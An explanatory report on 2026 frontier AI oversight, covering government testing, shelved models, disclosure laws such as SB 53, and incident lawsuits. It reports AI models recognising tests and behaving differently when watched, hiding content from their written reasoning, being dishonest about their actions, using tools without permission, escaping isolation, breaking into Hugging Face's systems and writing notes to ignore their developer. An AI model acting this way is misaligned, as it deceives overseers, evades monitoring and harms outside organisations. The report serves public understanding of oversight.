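Officials may also test a version of the model that the public never uses. After the government's test, a developer can keep training the model, change its safeguards or build better software around it. AISI's scores for Mythos Preview rose when AISI received a newer checkpoint. Section 3 of the executive order doesn't require a developer to submit the final version for another test.

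How well testers can draw out a model's capabilities depends partly on what the developer provides. The order lists protections for the developer's secrets but doesn't mention computing budgets, tools or a version of the model that won't refuse dangerous requests. The unpublished framework may cover these, but outsiders can't check. AISI tested Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, which gives a better idea of what the model can do but is little help in judging how well the safeguards would stop an ordinary customer.

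The US threshold also covers only hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide someone through making a dangerous virus would not count as a covered frontier model. AISI also tests models' abilities in chemistry and biology, and CAISI may do so outside the new process. The White House's new AI task force has commissioned a report that will cover biosecurity and control of AI models, according to The Next Web's *Trump's AI task force starts work* (2026). The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, in October.

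### When the model suspects a test

More time and computing power won't necessarily solve the problem of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its behavior. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

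Suppose a model breaks its rules in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it does not. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, testers will see it break the rules in

(0.96 × 1%) + (0.04 × 10%) ≈ 1.4%

of cases. Users whose requests look nothing like a test could see a rate seven times as high. Only the 96% comes from AISI, and considering the possibility of a test doesn't mean that a model will change its behavior. The difference would also be smaller if the model often suspected a test during ordinary use.

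When a model can recognize that it is being tested, some results are harder to trust than others. If it breaks into a simulated network, it has shown that it can, whether or not it recognized the test. If it fails, it may have lacked the ability or held back. Good behavior is the hardest result to trust, because the model may behave well only while it believes it is being tested.

Testers can look for signs of suspicion in the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but this may be getting less reliable. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any steps, including problems that AISI estimated would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only manage problems of about 6 minutes this way. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, but struggled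 to do so over very long texts. AISI gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

A model that can do more without writing it down could also consider, without leaving a record, whether it is being tested. If a future model rarely wrote that it suspected a test, that would not prove it was unaware of one. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's technical report on this work, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

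### What secrecy protects, and what it costs

There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A published list of hacking tasks could show attackers which targets a model can handle. Developers could also train for the tasks, or adjust a model to score just below the threshold for review. Confidentiality can also get testers better access, since a company risks less by handing over an unprotected model if its rivals won't read about the model's weaknesses.

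These reasons apply much better to test questions and working attacks than to the rules of the process. Attackers would gain little from knowing how a company becomes a trusted partner, how long a review lasts or whether developers must submit their final version. Seven pages could hardly contain a detailed set of hacking tests, so much of the withheld framework is probably about procedure. If some passages would help an attacker, the government could black them out and publish the rest, though it says that no part can be released.

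The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Without outside validation, a mistake in the benchmark could go unnoticed. The NSA also may not be a neutral judge, since it was already using Mythos Preview in April. The federation suggests having federally funded research centers check the tests, because many already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. This would allow an outside check without publishing the tests, though it would use up some of the 30 days.

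The federation also objects that there are no public criteria for trusted partners. The executive order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that might get access to covered models. Without criteria, a hospital can't tell whether it qualifies, and the public can't tell whether officials chose the organizations that most needed help or those with the best connections. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that such secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". El-Mallawany is suing the government, so this is not a neutral opinion, but even officials acting in good faith would make some mistakes that outsiders could catch.

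Secrecy also leaves people outside the process with less time to prepare. Tucker (2026) notes in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the new process could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI even while many of its details remain confidential. AISI's report on Mythos Preview shows that a government can warn the public without telling attackers much about how to break in. A company could use the report's warning about weakly defended networks to decide whether to improve its defenses.

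AI companies may arrange some outside checks themselves. In early December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by December 31, according to The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026). They also agreed to set up internal safety teams and announce plans for technical controls by the same date, and to have minimum standards for those controls by the end of January. The agreement is voluntary, sets no deadline for completing the audits and doesn't commit the companies to publishing the findings.

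## Models the public cannot use: internal and shelved systems

Governments try to test models before release. Some models have already changed what their developers can do by then, and others never reach the public.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The *Wall Street Journal* reported this first. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help, but did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, which measure how well a model keeps to what people want. It was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

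OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, gave these reasons in an interview with the *Journal*, and the company confirmed the decision to other media only after the story appeared, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The Associated Press called the decision a delay in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), while the *Journal* said OpenAI was scrapping the release. The *Journal*'s description was more accurate, since OpenAI moved on to a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*.

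After canceling the launch, OpenAI would still use the same base model for further research, according to Davis (2026) in *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, a short summary of the *Journal* article. That is reasonable, because researchers need a misbehaving model to study it. But OpenAI normally publishes a system card when it releases a model, so outsiders usually get less information about a model that it cancels.

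OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, helps explain where such a model might be in use. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of the post, OpenAI first trains and tests a model in an isolated environment. The model must pass tests of its alignment and of how easily people can monitor it before employees start using it for ordinary work, with access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI describes this step as a large change in risk.

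This general description doesn't show how widely GPT-6.1 Astra was used internally. The *Journal* mentioned internal testing, which could mean a few researchers in an isolated environment or many employees using the model every day. A model that hides what it has done is much more dangerous in the second case.

### Results without access

On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch reported that the manuscripts contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Mathematicians could not buy access to the model, but it affected their work immediately.

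Outsiders could learn more from these manuscripts than from a typical launch. They could check the proofs, and about 45% of the papers came with code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. That still left about 400 papers without such code. They also knew how often the model had failed. *New Math from OpenAI*, another post by Mowshowitz, says that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore made progress on about

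372 / 4,000 ≈ 9%

of them. With only the successes, readers could not have told a model that solves nearly everything from one that solves one problem in eleven.

But proofs can't show how a model behaves when it has access to a company's systems, or whether it is good at hacking. They also don't show when the model first became capable of such work, so an official could not use them to work out how long OpenAI had had this ability.

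OpenAI published a different kind of evidence on November 22, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. This was a record of its pretraining loss, which measures how badly its base models (models that have had only the initial round of training) predict text they have not seen. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th token that actually appears, its loss over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 2 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI used its own code as the test text.

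METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This is surprising because standard scaling laws suggest a slowdown. They have roughly the form

L = E + A / C^α

where C is the computing power used in training, E is the loss that no amount of computing can remove, and A and α are constants. Suppose α is 0.05 and the removable part of the loss starts at 1. Three successive tenfold increases in computing would then lower it by about 0.11, 0.10 and 0.09. To speed up the fall, a developer has to increase its computing much faster than before or find better methods.

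The record gave outsiders an early sign of faster progress before any product launch. OpenAI also said that AI could conceivably produce an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. The loss alone doesn't show whether the faster progress came from more computing or from better methods. A hospital also can't use it to judge whether the next model will be better at breaking into its network, because researchers still can't reliably predict particular skills from average error. Outsiders can't easily compare OpenAI with its rivals either, because that would require testing the rivals' models on the same private code.

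OpenAI wants perplexity to become a common measure of progress, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). This would require a shared text that no developer had trained on, perhaps held by an independent body.

### The break-in of July 2026

In July, AI agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the AI-sharing platform. OpenAI never planned to release the main model involved, so a rule that applied only to models about to be released would not have covered it.

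On July 5, OpenAI began treating trouble on one of its internal systems as a security incident, according to 日本時事新聞. On July 21 it announced that its models were responsible, Fatimah (2026) reported the next day in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Hugging Face knew of OpenAI's role by then, because its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. Officials knew by July 21 at the latest, because the announcement was public.

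More detailed accounts came later. Fortune (2026) described a 23-page report from Hugging Face on July 29, along with a short update from OpenAI. OpenAI published its full report on August 26, 52 days after it began its response. Delangue said the incident proved that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

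On September 16 OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that in one case an unreleased model in the Astra family had written instructions in its own notes to ignore its developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such notes. In another case, models had tried to hide their mistakes while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol.

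OpenAI also promised to disclose simple cases within 6 business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving other organizations will generally take longer. A repeat of the July break-in would therefore probably be among the slowest to be disclosed, even though outsiders would most need a quick warning in such a case. A separate private warning to the victim would help. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says OpenAI supports requiring developers to notify an organization promptly in writing if their models get around its security and reach protected systems or data.

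OpenAI's internal monitoring has become faster. On September 20 it detected an agent that had bypassed its isolation during training and was sending questions to an outside chatbot. The alert came within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the task ran for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It says it can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though this helps only if someone gives the order quickly.

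### Why internal use matters

The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself. One reason is that developers use their newest models to build the next ones. Lehane wrote in September that AI agents could do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days, although AI systems were not yet improving themselves without human help. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average, according to Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

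Making researchers four times as productive speeds up progress by less than four times, because they still have to wait for experiments to finish. But even a smaller speedup gives the developer a growing advantage. If a private model doubles the pace of research, a company that keeps it private for four months makes eight months of progress at the old pace, while rivals without such a model make four.

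Only a few people control this advantage, and they can use it on a scale that few customers could afford. OpenAI, for example, combined 10,000 agents to work on the Navier-Stokes problem. An outsider who later gets the same model may therefore not get the same capability.

A flawed model can also do more damage when its developer uses it internally than when an ordinary customer uses it. Charnock and colleagues warn that it could distort safety research, put weaknesses into important code or corrupt the training data of its successors.

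### How far the public is behind

Developers rarely announce when they start using a model, so outsiders have to estimate the gap from a few dates:

| Model | Earliest date outsiders can establish | Similar model on general sale | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, wide internal use | June 9, Fable 5 | 105 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Before June 12, when officials had seen its abilities | July 9 | More than 27 days |
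| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 28, cancellation | November, GPT-6.2 Astra | At least 34 days |

These gaps are mostly minimums, because each model existed before the date in the second column. An early tester had used GPT-5.6 for months before its release. A reasonable guess is that the public was two to four months behind in 2026, but three examples from two companies are too few for a more exact estimate.

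The gap was longer for hacking because Fable 5's safeguards blocked most cybersecurity work. The gap for the research model in the July break-in has no end date.

A lead of a few months matters more when progress is fast. If the length of tasks that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as recent METR results suggest, a developer with a 105-day lead has models that can finish tasks almost twice as long as publicly available models can.

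OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated August 18, gave the public preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. A warning like this doesn't shorten the gap before release, but it gives other people a chance to prepare.

### What developers could disclose

Charnock and colleagues list the information that developers should share about models they use for sensitive internal work, such as AI research or maintaining their own systems. Their definition includes models that are also on sale, since a public model can have much more power inside the company that made it. They divide the information into four categories:

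| Category | Examples | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Test scores, differences from public models, share of computing used | Outsiders can see sudden jumps and how quickly AI is automating research | Rivals learn the company's strategy and may speed up |
| Usage | Tasks, how long models work without human direction, how much of their work experts review | Outsiders can judge how large an accident could be | The company reveals its methods and may attract criticism |
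| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, attempts to fool the monitors, results of alignment tests | Experts can confirm that safeguards work and find weaknesses | Attackers or misaligned models could learn how to evade the safeguards |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, plans for responding to bad behavior | Outsiders can see who controls the models and whether anyone checks them | Companies may avoid examining themselves closely, or point to a rival with weaker rules |

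To reduce the risks, they suggest publishing summaries and giving the details confidentially to regulators or independent evaluators. If a company can't disclose everything, they would have it disclose four things first: which bad behaviors it watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models, what safeguards it uses, and how much of the work on its training systems is reviewed by experts.

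The difference in abilities is the most useful of these for people who need to prepare, and even a general statement about it could serve as a warning.

Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. The second condition matters because, under the 90-day rule alone, a report on Mythos Preview's wide internal use could have come as late as May 25, seven weeks after Anthropic announced the model and 15 days before Fable 5 went on sale.

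The reports would also have to be accurate. California's SB 53 and some other laws already require developers to report on the risks of internal use. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a false statement could be used against them later. This seems optimistic, since an alarming report could bring restrictions, and companies can easily be vague when asked how abilities "broadly" differ.

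Outside checks would help more. METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a risk report it has published.

### The argument against delaying release

If the danger starts with internal models, delaying public release could make matters worse. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the summer of 2026, argues that developers should not delay a release unless they also slow development and internal use.

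The essay is mainly about AI systems that could one day take control from people, or help a small group do so. If a company uses a model with bad aims to do most of the research on a more capable successor, the model can pass those aims on. By the time the successor is ready for public release, it may be able to hide its aims or influence the release decision, and competition will push the company to sell it. A safety test just before release would therefore come too late.

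When a developer delays a model's release for a long time, everyone else is left using weaker models. The public has less chance to understand what is coming, independent researchers can't study the best systems, and a few companies and officials hold most of the power. The essay suggests that when a model can do nearly all AI research by itself, its developer should release it to the public before using it for that research.

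The main objection to releasing models is misuse, because anyone who can buy a model can try to use it for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Release also helps rival developers speed up their own research. The essay accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but considers the effect over one to five years unclear, because regular releases reveal risks and let more defenders use the tools. A long delay could also end in a sudden jump in capabilities that society is less prepared for than a series of small steps.

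The events of 2026 support the essay's concern about internal use. Delaying a release would not have prevented the July break-in. Canceling GPT-6.1 Astra protected customers from a deceptive model, but it did not necessarily end OpenAI's own use of the underlying system. The pause in training from September 20 to October 1 was closer to what the essay recommends, because it slowed work inside the company too.

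The case for releasing Mythos Preview immediately is weaker. The essay may well be right that the model posed little risk of a global catastrophe, but it could still have helped criminals attack hospitals and banks. Anthropic's partners used the delay to repair flaws. Although the public could not use the model, AISI had published a detailed evaluation of its hacking ability in April. Delay does much less harm to public understanding when outsiders can test the model and publish what they find.

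Public access also doesn't guarantee understanding. Anyone could use GPT-5 on its launch day, and many people still concluded that AI progress was slowing. Wider access does more to spread power than to spread understanding, since customers can use the model without applying to become approved partners.

A middle course is to give selected researchers and officials access to a model without releasing it publicly. They could look for dangerous abilities and prepare defenses with little added risk of misuse, if they kept the model secure. The essay argues that this would miss most of the benefits of public release. That seems right about spreading power, since whoever chose the users would keep control, but too pessimistic about safety, because a few skilled testers with good access can find problems that millions of ordinary users would not notice.

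Such access would do the most good if it began when the developer started using the model internally and the testers could publish their main findings. For Mythos Preview, access would have begun on February 24, six weeks before the announcement.

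## California's SB 53 and other disclosure laws

When a developer starts using a new model internally, it mostly decides for itself what to tell outsiders, but California now requires some of that disclosure. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first US law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, about three months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

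Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*) and to hire an outside auditor every year (ZwillGen, 2025). After the veto, a working group that Newsom had convened recommended a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). SB 53 followed from that report. A California State Assembly analysis described the bill as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

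### Who has to comply

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started training, a frontier model. The text of the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines this as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A common estimate of the operations in a model's initial training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

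6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

This is about a thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, which reasoned roughly as well as OpenAI's o1, so computing power is an imperfect guide to ability. Starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition.

Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses.

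The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

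Read literally, this definition leaves out much of what made Mythos Preview alarming. Its cyberattack clause covers only attacks without human oversight, so it doesn't apply when a criminal closely directs a model through an attack on a power company, however much damage the attack does. Anthropic and OpenAI publish hacking results anyway, but another developer could assess only unsupervised attacks and argue that it had complied with the law.

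### What is due, and who can read it

| Event | What the law requires | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|
| The law takes effect | Large developers publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year | The public |
| A large developer makes a material change to its framework | It publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days | The public |
| A large developer uses its models internally | It summarizes any assessment of the catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses | California's Office of Emergency Services |
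| A developer discovers a critical safety incident | It reports the incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services, or the police or another suitable authority for the 24-hour report |
| A developer deploys a model | It publishes a transparency report by the same day | The public |
| Each year from January 1, 2027 | The Office of Emergency Services summarizes the incident reports without identifying anyone | The legislature and the governor |

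In the framework, a company has to explain its general approach to setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, using outside evaluators, protecting unreleased models from theft and managing the risks of internal use. People can read it long before a new model comes out, but they can't learn from it what that model can do.

The transparency report is the first document about a particular model that the law requires a developer to publish. In it, a large developer must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. The developer can publish the report when the model goes on sale, so the law doesn't guarantee the public any lead time.

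Staged release can improve on this. SB 53 treats a model as deployed once a third party can use it, so the report should be due when the first trusted partners get access, even if general availability is months away. Anthropic published Mythos Preview's system card 63 days before Fable 5 went on sale. However, access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model doesn't count as deployment. Some customers had Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it, and the company described their use as testing. A developer could therefore delay its report by calling its early customers testers.

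### How early the state finds out

The summaries of internal risk can reach the state before a release, but they may not arrive in time. Suppose that a developer sends one every 90 days and starts using a new model at a random point in that cycle. If the model goes on sale g days later, and g is no more than 90, the chance that a summary falls due in between is

g / 90

If a model goes on sale after 30 days of internal use, there is a one in three chance that a summary falls due before the sale. Mythos Preview was in wide internal use 105 days before Fable 5 went on sale. With a gap that long, a summary would always fall due between 15 and 105 days before the sale. Even then, the developer has to summarize only the assessments it has made, and it can choose a slower schedule if that is reasonable.

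Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries of internal risk, and the public can't obtain them under California's records law. SB 53 allows officials to pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't give the same permission for the summaries. The state could therefore receive an early warning about a new hacking ability and have no clear way to alert a hospital. Publishing even a short statement of how internal models differ from public ones, as Charnock and colleagues suggest, would avoid this problem.

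SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a violation of the law or a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

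Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed who qualifies for its whistleblower protection. An engineer who discovers by accident that a model has escaped its test environment might not qualify, although California's older whistleblower law still protects employees who report lawbreaking. The new protection also doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or to a company the model has attacked.

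### A break-in the law did not cover

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Unauthorized access to a model's parameters or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but by then more than 50 people may be dead or seriously injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

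*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. A lawyer might argue that the law's rule about deceptive models covered the break-in, but would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that the deception made a catastrophe more likely.

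This gap is serious because an attack that hurts nobody can reveal a new danger while there is still time to fix the weakness behind it. The definition also leaves out sudden jumps in ability, so a developer whose model's score on a hacking test doubled overnight would have no incident to report.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from practices the state considers dangerous (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter to the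 case, because a plaintiff in an unfair competition case can rely on violations of other laws.

OpenAI doesn't dispute the break-in. It has said its AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers.

The state alleges, among other things, that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

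The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident it knew about. Bonta had opened a formal investigation of the break-in and served a subpoena around the end of September, as the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

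If that is true, California had to investigate and sue for information that a broader reporting rule would have provided within 15 days. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had reported any of the 80 incidents under SB 53, because such reports are confidential.

Four advocacy groups filed a separate suit, dated November 12, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI agents got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, among other incidents. These allegations are also untested.

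Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's own penalties, so the groups could not have done so. The penalties apply only to large developers, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes just over $500 million a year, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers. Penalties for several violations could add up, but these companies probably worry more about bad publicity or a broader lawsuit.

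### The first year

Developers published more as the legal deadlines approached. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published and updated fuller frameworks. But the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. Without a numerical threshold, a promise to act when a model's hacking ability becomes "significant" is almost impossible to check.

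In December 2025, just before the law took effect, researchers scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The researchers acknowledged that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Scoring the current frameworks the same way would show how much they have improved under SB 53.

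Voluntary disclosure had been getting worse. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on how much they reveal about their models and business practices. *They asked for regulation*, an unsigned blog post from Control Plane Labs, reports that the average score fell from 58 to 41 in a year. The 2025 edition added some new questions and companies, so the two averages aren't fully comparable. Stronger evidence is that the share of companies submitting their own reports dropped from 74% to 30%. Anthropic, which had publicly called for transparency, did not submit one. The index covers much more than dangerous capabilities, but these results support the case for a legal requirement.

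In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a study by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) of how to put SB 53 into practice. They see the law as a response to a dilemma. If policymakers act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Requiring companies to disclose evidence now should help policymakers write better rules later.

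Singer and colleagues list some basic questions that were still open a year after the law passed: which companies it should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through information about incidents. They recommend that California build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The contributors know the subject well, but some now have a stake in it. One has since joined Anthropic, another works at the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the study's advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

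Singer and colleagues also write that the "trust but verify" approach gives government bodies the power to check companies' claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 provides no systematic way to do this, so enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text of the law supports the objection, since it doesn't give any agency the power to test a model or routinely inspect a company's test records. A developer has to describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but the law sets no minimum for how much the evaluators must do.

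### Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union's AI Act can alert officials earlier, before a model's training ends. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, more than 10^25 operations in training, a tenth of California's threshold. The notice covers the model's scale but not its abilities.

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Those who sign its safety chapter generally send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on a model by the time they put it on the European market. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The public therefore gets less detail than European officials do, and has no guarantee of learning anything before release.

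New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, compared with California's usual 15 days. The shorter deadline would help officials respond, but it wouldn't give the public any more warning.

Illinois has since passed its own law, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. Congress could still undo much of this state regulation, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

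### Too much paperwork, or too little testing?

SB 53 adds little work for a company that already writes system cards, and the state laws are similar enough that a developer can use much of the same material for each. Some critics still worry about the combined burden of state laws, and conflicting rules are a reasonable concern. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* pointed to more than 1,000 AI-related bills pending across the country and argued that California and New York should not set policy for everyone.

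Companies also fear that disclosure will expose their secrets. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a different California law, which covers training data. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). SB 53 requires much less. Developers publish summaries, and they may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to explain each type of redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. These rules protect companies well, but readers have to trust that the redacted passages were sensitive.

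The objection that SB 53 doesn't require good testing is much harder to answer. The law requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so a company that promises more takes on more legal risk. A developer that promises to run each hacking test 80 times and stops at 40 has broken the law, while one that promises "appropriate testing" and runs each test five times probably has not. Lawyers at both companies would have good reason to recommend vaguer promises.

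SB 53's ban on misleading statements helps a little. It covers launch claims that exaggerate a catastrophic risk as well as those that play it down. But it exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, and a weak test can lead to an honest mistake. A developer that ran a test only five times could truthfully report that its model never succeeded, and SB 53 doesn't specifically require it to disclose the number of attempts.

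## Proposals for testing and disclosure before release

SB 53 makes developers describe their tests, but it gives no agency the power to check the results or stop a release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to go much further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of progress across the industry. Amodei rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

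### What Amodei's plan would reveal

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes a proposal that would require companies to assess a frontier model's risks when they begin training it and again when they begin using it internally. Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents. The most sensitive information would go to independent evaluators, regulators or both.

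An assessment at the start of training could contain only plans and forecasts, because nobody can reliably predict which skills a model will develop. Regulators would learn much more from an assessment at the start of internal use, because by then the company could test the model.

Government agencies, or organizations they license, would also test each model for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block a release, or even training and internal use. It would have to follow a set procedure, because Amodei wants to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The government had hastily restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June.

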